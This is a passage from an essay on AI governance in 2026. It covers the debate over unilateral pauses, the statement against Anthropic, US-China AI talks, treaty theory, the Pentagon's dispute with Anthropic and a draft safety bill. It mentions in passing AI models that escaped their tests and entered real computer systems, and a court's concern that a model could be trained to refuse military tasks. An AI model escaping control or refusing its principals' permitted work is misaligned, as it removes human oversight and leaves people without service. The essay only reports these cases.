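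If about half of the organisations signed, each comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a collapse like the one in the clause-counting example, but not a difference of 5 points. The additional 770 words in the long texts should only explain the short text. If they contained new demands, the experiment would again confuse the effect of length with the effect of asking for more. A further version could add a clause that some recipients wanted, such as liability for present harms, to see whether it attracted more organisations than it repelled.

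There are fewer than 400 frontier developers and fewer than 400 governments, so a trusted intermediary could instead show each one several drafts in private and ask which it would sign and which clause it would remove first. Some might exaggerate their objections because they expect to negotiate. The intermediary could reduce this by agreeing beforehand that any draft that enough parties accept would become the public text, with their names on it.

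## Does a shared goal produce shared action that lasts?

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued in public over whether the companies building it should stop. They shared the goal of avoiding catastrophe, and several also agreed that the best policy would be a pause that every country and company joined. They disagreed about what to do if no such pause happened.

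### One goal, opposite plans

The essayist Scott Alexander started the quarrel in October with "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Under SURA, the company's worried employees should also quit, including those who work on safety, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if others keep racing.

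Alexander opposes this. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, Plan A is a worldwide pause and Plan C is everything people might do without one. In Plan C, the safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make a very powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. If the careful companies stopped and their most worried employees left, Plan C would be left to people who worry less.

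Two people who want only to survive can disagree about whether careful AI companies should stay in the race if they disagree about how much stopping would raise the chance of a worldwide pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause has a 20% chance if the careful companies stay in, and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Without a pause, survival is 60% likely if careful companies lead the race and 40% likely if they have dropped out. Staying in then gives an overall chance of survival of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%. Stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to 52% to do as well.

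Someone who thinks the careful companies are hardly safer than the rest might put the chance of survival without a pause at 45%, rather than 60%, if those companies lead. Stopping would then need to raise the chance of a pause to only 28%, which a few well-publicised resignations might plausibly do.

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks many actions help both plans, and he expects moderate versions of SURA to help Plan C more than they hurt it. He also finds the practical differences smaller than they first appear, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

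Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment research and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose far less this way than by closing down. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. But Irving thinks a conditional promise would be difficult to keep, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

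Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised the most fundamental objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares Plan C with a jingoistic plan from an American technology entrepreneur. He thinks the two plans differ greatly in tone but work in almost the same way. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that they will be ahead when the technology becomes truly dangerous.

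Buterin uses one of Alexander's own ideas to argue against him. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C lacks this asymmetry, because any company that believes it is the careful one can follow the plan, even if it is wrong. If three rivals all believe this, all three accelerate, and none gets the lead that was supposed to allow time for the safety work.

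Buterin suspects, with only medium confidence, that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that this shift explains both the crude and the refined arguments for getting ahead. Roughly, large-coalition thinkers look for ways of acting that would make the world better if everyone adopted them, including people they distrust. Small-coalition thinkers want a group with good intentions to win first and do good afterwards.

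The distinction is useful here because a small coalition can sincerely want to prevent catastrophe without expecting to do so with everyone else. If it succeeds, it will also hold most of the power over the choices that are still open.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he had always favoured bargains in which everybody wins. He wants a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might not manage it. Buterin's objection is strongest when the companies can't tell who is really careful, and Alexander's is strongest when the rivals would certainly carry on. Neither man can settle the disagreement by appealing to the goal they share.

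### A statement against a former ally

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center organised a statement against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

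The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Other signatories are Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Oliver Hart, the theorist of incomplete contracts. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

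*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything". PauseAI wants companies to stop, and Verdon's movement wants them to go faster. Both could sign the text because it contains no policy for Anthropic or anyone else to follow. It also offers different reasons to sign, so someone who doubts that AI will escape human control can still object to one company amassing power. This very broad coalition would probably split over what Anthropic should do next.

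One of the charges concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on the risks of its models.

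Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also thought that no single developer could put some of the strongest safeguards in place without government help. Alexander makes the same case for Plan C, but Anthropic has a large financial interest in it. The argument could still be correct, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the promise.

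Anthropic rejects the accusation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful, and remained true to that vision. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports the promise alongside doubts from legal experts. A trust with a public mission can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve the trust.

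Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve future ones, and it wants other companies to delay too (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said that no particular incident caused the delay. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

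In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and in November it chose to delay. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to slow down but wants to decide when. A rival thinking of following would find a binding promise more useful, because it can't plan around a decision that Anthropic may reverse in January. But an actual delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than an untested promise.

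*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. That is mildly reassuring about stock market pressure, but six weeks is short, and shareholders may have expected the company to earn more if it was more trusted.

### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States reached their agreement on AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Under the terms reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

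The published terms do not limit the models either country may train, how its military may use them, or the chips it may buy, and there are no inspections. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the November meeting was still due, and it is unclear whether it took place.

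The talks are also tied to trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. AP's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. A dispute over tariffs or rare earths could therefore interrupt the AI talks, even if neither side had changed its mind about the danger.

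In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the talks lapsed. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worth stating, though neither country had shown any wish to hand those decisions to a machine.

A communication channel between governments can be useful even if it doesn't limit what either of them does. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American power stations, a quick warning could stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Both governments want to avoid that mistake, so neither needs to be forced to keep the channel open. But the channel only helps if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his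 American counterpart.

In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She thought this made it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together". The article also reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both slowed their companies' work that month, and that Amodei warned Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

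### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

The economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty that nobody could force them to obey in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). For such a treaty to last, members must prefer staying in to leaving, and outsiders must prefer staying out to joining. Barrett found that it can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve on their own.

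His reasoning applies to any shared benefit, so suppose ten countries can each practise some restraint in developing AI. Every unit of restraint is worth 1 to each of the ten because it makes them all safer. The loss to the country that practises it rises steeply. It equals half the square of the number of units, which is 0.5 for one unit, 4.5 for three and 50 for ten.

A country acting alone chooses one unit, because a second would cost it more than it would gain. Treaty members choose what is best for the group, so each provides as many units as the treaty has members. The table shows the result.

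| Treaty members | Units of restraint by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

All ten countries would be far better off if they all joined the treaty than if none did. But a country that left the full treaty would raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5, because the other nine would still be doing a lot. Members keep leaving until three remain. At that point, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and a fourth country would get 14 by joining but 15.5 by staying out. The treaty of three achieves about 12% of the total gain from full cooperation.

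Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise also fits the example. If one country practised three units of restraint while the other nine practised one each, that country would end up with 7.5 instead of 9.5. Irving's conditional pause is meant to avoid this loss, since a pause is worth more if others copy it.

An agreement between two countries would be easier to sustain. If only the United States and China mattered, each would get 1.5 from acting alone and 2 from a treaty requiring two units each. Leaving openly would end the treaty and return both to 1.5. But a country that secretly did one unit while the other did two would get 2.5, so the treaty would need inspectors good enough to make secrecy difficult. The small number of frontier developers and host countries is therefore an advantage, but only if verification works.

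Barrett's model treats each unit of restraint as equally useful. But catastrophe may instead follow once recklessness passes a certain level. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied this case with groups of ten people who could contribute money to prevent a shared loss. When the players knew exactly how much was needed, most groups raised it. When they knew only a range, they almost always fell short. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so AI resembles the second game.

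Widespread compliance with an agreement can therefore be a misleading sign of cooperation. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that governments often keep treaties because the treaties require little of them. They were replying to some scholars of international law who had argued that countries usually obey treaties and that enforcement matters less than people think. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves countries from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

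In the ten-country example, a treaty requiring one unit each would have perfect compliance and change nothing. If the treaty instead required three units each and three countries did only one, compliance would fall to 70%, but total restraint would rise from 10 units to 24. The Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear weapons probably resembles the one-unit treaty. The new incident channel probably adds little restraint either, but its value lies in communication.

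A treaty can be broad without requiring less of every member. Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes largely from assuming that all members take on the same duty. Suppose three countries would accept up to ten, six and two units of restraint. Under a uniform rule, a treaty of all three can require only two units each, for a total of six. Without the most reluctant country, the treaty could require six units each, for a total of 12. If each country takes on as much as it would accept, all three can join and the total is 18.

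An AI treaty could easily divide duties in this way. The United States and China might limit training, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines might track where they go, and countries with large data centres might admit inspectors. A country that trains no frontier models could join in return for access to medical AI. This would answer some objections from governments that put development first. It would help less with the two countries that matter most, because Washington and Beijing would compare their duties line by line. If each would accept a limit only because the other accepted the same one, neither would want a treaty that set different limits for them.

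### How the ozone agreement deepened

The best evidence that a shallow agreement can become a deep one comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to cooperate on research and share information about threats to the layer. They did not agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. On paper, the convention was not much stronger than the US–China dialogue.

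Two and a half years later, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use altogether and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

Evidence of danger was part of the reason. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. But researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were to blame when governments signed the protocol, so proof cannot explain the first cuts, though it probably helps explain why the parties went further in 1990.

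American self-interest also mattered. Barrett's later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites official American estimates that cutting CFCs, even alone, would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. DuPont, the largest producer, saw a market for substitutes and preferred international limits to purely American ones.

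The treaty's rules then discouraged countries from staying out. Members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join could lose its suppliers and customers. In the ten-country example, a penalty slightly above 1.5 would persuade the fourth country to join, and one above 31.5 would keep all ten in. Members could also tighten the limits on gases already covered without negotiating a new treaty.

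Finally, the duties differed: developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid developing countries' additional costs through the fund. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. This largely fits Gilligan's argument.

The Montreal Protocol is less encouraging for broad treaties than it looks. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that countries' early cuts in CFCs were consistent with what they would have done for their own reasons, so the protocol's first phase may have required less extra effort than its text suggests. Starting with a weak agreement also doesn't guarantee a stronger one. Climate negotiators copied the method, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified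 Kyoto and Canada withdrew.

AI has some of the features that helped in Montreal. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a treaty could reserve them for members, much as the protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But AI lacks the most helpful feature, a substitute that lets producers keep their customers. Governments could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, whereas a company that gives up the most capable model may have nothing as valuable to sell. Amodei's slower pace is a possible substitute if customers will accept it. The closest equivalent to the ozone hole is probably the series of break-ins in 2026, when AI models escaped their tests and entered real computer systems. The break-ins helped bring about voluntary delays, but two months after the first one, the US and China agreed only to talk.

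### From truce to consensus

Rawls also thought that a weak agreement could become a strong one, though for different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* he describes how people who accept a constitution only as a truce might later support it on principle. Most people's religious or philosophical views are loose enough that people can come to value the constitution before asking whether it follows from those views. If they later notice a conflict, they may change their views instead of giving up the constitution.

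The first result is what Rawls calls a constitutional consensus. The parties now accept elections and some political rights as matters of principle, but share no deeper idea of a just society. This consensus is more likely to last if basic rights are beyond ordinary political bargaining, people can see whether officials are applying the rules fairly, and institutions encourage compromise. As the parties see one another follow the rules, they trust one another more.

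Rawls then explains why the agreement might grow. A group that needs votes has to persuade people outside it, so it learns to argue from ideas that others share. Disputes also arise that the original rules don't cover, and settling them extends the agreement to new subjects. This can eventually produce an overlapping consensus.

All of this happens inside institutions where the same parties meet repeatedly and can see who has kept the rules. The US–China agreement has little of that so far. It sets hardly any rules, so neither side can earn much trust by keeping them. It is not yet even a modus vivendi, or truce, on AI development, because that would require each side to hold something back. The channel could slowly change this, because a government that reports an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies gives its rival a reason to believe its next report.

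The slowdowns by Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to a modus vivendi, though neither company has bound itself to the other. Both present caution as a moral duty and could sincerely believe it, but Anthropic's reasoning in February made its restraint depend on what competitors did, as it would in a truce. The statement against Anthropic is an incompletely theorized agreement on a single verdict. Alexander, Buterin and Irving come closest to an overlapping consensus because each has moral reasons to want to prevent a catastrophe, but their consensus covers only that goal, not how an AI company should act.

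The ozone treaties suggest that governments can cooperate without first undergoing the moral change Rawls describes. Countries with quite selfish motives built a deep agreement in five years because the rules made joining worthwhile. For people who expect superintelligence soon, this is a more useful precedent than religious toleration, which took generations.

Some coming events could show whether AI restraint can last. If Anthropic begins training in January and its competitors have not slowed down, its delay will have been short and will not have led to wider restraint. If a competitor matches the delay, or Anthropic extends it after a rival releases a better model, restraint will have survived some competition. For the two governments, the first useful sign would be one of them using the channel to warn the other about a failure it could have hidden.

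The strongest evidence that a shared goal produces lasting shared action would be a limit on AI training that two countries both observed, as confirmed by inspections, and that at least one would otherwise have exceeded. If the countries were equally powerful, even several years of compliance might be only a truce. There would be much less doubt if one country pulled clearly ahead, could safely break the agreement, and still kept to it.

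## Who decides what the agreement leaves open?

Two countries that kept to a limit on AI training would still have to settle who controls the permitted systems, what armies may do with them and who benefits from them. Critics of a minimal agreement expect the strongest parties to decide these questions. Unequal parties have agreed to avoid a disaster before, so we can check who decided what those agreements left open.

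Where the strong did, there are three possible explanations:

- the thin agreement let them, and a fuller one would have stopped them
- they would have prevailed whatever the text contained
- the weak got a poor share, but a better one than they would have had with no agreement

Suppose the weaker parties would have got an outcome worth 20 with no agreement and got 35 with a thin one. The thin agreement left them 15 better off. Whether a fuller agreement would have been better still for them depends on how the stronger parties would have responded to it. If the stronger parties had signed and complied, the weaker parties might have got 50. If the stronger parties had signed but ignored the extra clauses, the weaker parties would still have got 35. If the stronger parties had refused to sign, the weaker parties would have got only 20.

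### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is probably the closest thing to a worldwide agreement on avoiding one kind of catastrophe. It divides its members into two classes. The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, and in return has a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

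Article VI of the treaty obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. But it sets no deadline and appoints nobody to judge whether the negotiations are in good faith. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the obligation at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Two years later the court dismissed the case against Britain because it found no legal dispute between the two countries. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

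India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats had argued since the mid-1960s that a treaty should restrain existing arsenals as well as new ones. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although it had neither joined the treaty nor disarmed.

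The states without nuclear weapons had one good chance to bargain, when the treaty's 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it. Indonesia and several other countries proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time, which would have preserved the leverage of the states without nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and promised a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the United States never ratified it and it is still not in force. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist either, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for a conference on creating it.

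Many of the weaker states then negotiated their own treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every country that joins. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons.

The NPT's members met again in New York in the spring of 2026. Delegates from 130 states negotiated for four weeks but failed to agree on a final document, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An important reason was the draft's statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

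This was the third review conference in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, RIA Novosti (2026) reported, but that view is easier to take for a state that already has nuclear weapons. The failure is weak evidence about Article VI, because all three conferences deadlocked over a regional issue, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Goodman thinks the conferences should stop focusing on such issues. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses.

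This inequality has lasted, but the weapons have spread slowly. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection and pressure also kept allies such as West Germany and South Korea from building their own. Arsenals have also shrunk, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026.

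The five nuclear states had their weapons before the treaty, so its thin text can't have created the inequality. A disarmament deadline would probably not have removed it either. France and China didn't join even the lenient version until 1992, and it is hard to imagine the superpowers signing a strict one in 1968. Weaker countries also seem to have gained from the treaty. Mexico is safer if Brazil and Argentina have no bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but nearly every other country has stayed in.

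The strongest argument that the treaty's text hurt weaker states is that they did not get the renewable term considered in 1995. Even with a renewable term, their leverage would have been the threat to let the treaty lapse, and a lapse would have endangered them as much as anyone.

The NPT also shows that setting a procedure is not enough to protect weaker parties. Amendments to the treaty need a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so any of the five can block a change to its own privileges.

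### After the war is won

MIRI compares its proposed halt to a wartime coalition, and such coalitions have to deal with what comes after victory. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defeat Germany but agreed on much less about what would follow. In October 1944, Churchill and Stalin divided influence by percentage on a sheet of paper, with the Soviet Union getting 90% in Romania and Britain 90% in Greece. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt joined them in promising free elections in liberated Europe, and specifically in Poland.

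The Red Army already held Poland when the agreement was made at Yalta. Roosevelt's chief of staff, William Leahy, complained there that the wording was so elastic that the Soviets could stretch it all the way to Washington without breaking it. Roosevelt replied that it was the best he could do for Poland, blaming the balance of strength rather than the text. Before the January 1947 election, the communists arrested opponents and disqualified candidates, and they then falsified the count.

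Austria is a useful comparison. Soviet troops occupied Vienna and the east of the country, but Austria held free elections in November 1945. The following June, the four occupying powers agreed that most Austrian laws would take effect unless all four objected within 31 days, so the Soviet Union could not block these laws on its own. The occupying powers withdrew in 1955, and Austria remained a democracy.

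The voting rule may have helped. But Austria also had American, British and French troops, which Poland did not, and Stalin cared more about Poland because Germany had invaded through it. These differences make it impossible to tell how much the rule mattered. The position of the armies probably explains more, because it also fits Greece, where British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens in December 1944 and Stalin did not intervene.

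In China, the party that looked stronger at the start of the alliance eventually lost. When the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, the Nationalists led the recognised government and had by far the larger army. The Communist Party then grew from about 40,000 members in 1937 to about 1.2 million in 1945. In January 1946, with the American general George Marshall mediating, the two sides agreed on a ceasefire and a plan for a coalition government. They had agreed on a procedure, but each kept its own army and thought it could win. Full-scale war had resumed by the summer, and by the end of 1949 the Communists controlled the mainland.

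The claim that the strong prevail is testable only if "the strong" means the party that was stronger at the time of the agreement. By that definition it fails here, because the Communists were the weaker party and gained a great deal from the truce. They were stronger by 1949, but if "the strong" means whoever wins in the end, the claim can never be wrong. A company or state that leads in AI might conclude that a pause mostly helps whoever is behind, and be less willing to join one.

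The Allies planned part of the peace much more carefully. In July 1944, ten months before Germany surrendered, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They also settled how each institution would make decisions, with votes weighted mainly by members' financial contributions.

Early planning did not make the parties equal. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted a new international currency and rules that put pressure on countries with trade surpluses as well as deficits. The United States had the surplus, and Britain needed its money, so the final design was mostly American. The Soviet Union took part in the conference but never joined.

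Yet the rules have outlasted the balance of power that produced them. China now has the world's second-largest economy but only about 6% of the Fund's votes, roughly the same as Japan, whose economy is much smaller. So a procedure can limit a newly powerful country's influence, though here it benefits countries that were strong earlier. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. The rules also did not always constrain the strongest member. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold without asking the others, although the system of fixed exchange rates depended on that exchange.

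### A safety institute changes its name

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The government promised the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

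The institute kept studying loss of control. Its remit therefore lost much of what AI ethicists care about but kept nearly everything that safety advocates care about. Critics of a minimal goal predict this outcome, but it is hard to blame on a narrow agreement, because the Bletchley Declaration and the institute's original mission both covered bias. Neither gave anyone outside the government a right to be consulted, and a minister can change the priorities of an institute he funds.

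The American government dropped "safety" from the name of its institute four months later, which suggests that a change in politics mattered more than the wording of any declaration. The ethicists may still have gained from having, for 15 months, a public body with access to leading models and a mission that included bias, and some of them will welcome its work on child abuse. If Parliament had set the remit by law, Kyle would have needed a vote to change it. He would probably have won, because his party had a majority of more than 150 seats, but he would have had to defend the change in public.

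### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 extinction statement, which did not mention military use. In 2026 their companies made different choices about it.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The Center for AI Safety reports that the Pentagon eventually signed a contract with OpenAI that allows autonomous "kill chains", the steps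 from choosing a target to using lethal force.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the March designation, which rested on a different law.

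The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, that the Pentagon could not use an old version forever, and that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open refusal, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree.

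Each side feared that the other would decide whether to allow uses neither had foreseen, which is the problem that the theory of incomplete contracts describes. But they had foreseen the two uses they quarrelled over, and the contract prohibited both by name. The Pentagon responded by demanding a new contract. Specific terms gave Anthropic little protection from a customer that could punish it and buy elsewhere.

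If the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also promised in 2023 not to supply fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon might have found it harder to replace Claude. This is a guess, because the Pentagon might instead have used the same law against all three or bought from a fourth company. The case fits the view that the strong prevail, although Anthropic kept its policy and lost a customer. It doesn't support the idea that the weak gained from the extinction statement, because neither side relied on it.

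Congress could have decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but it had not. A cabinet member and a company disagreed about the question, and judges then had to interpret a procurement law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile proposed its own rules for who may stop a dangerous model. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to meet the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in California's SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

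Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order to do so. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The law would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

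Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026) makes the fullest case against the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. FRONTIER would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the government or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

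That omission could matter a lot. Suppose blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm to society and releasing a dangerous one does 100. A judge who weighed both errors would block any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, while a judge who had to find danger more likely than not would release a model with a 40% chance.

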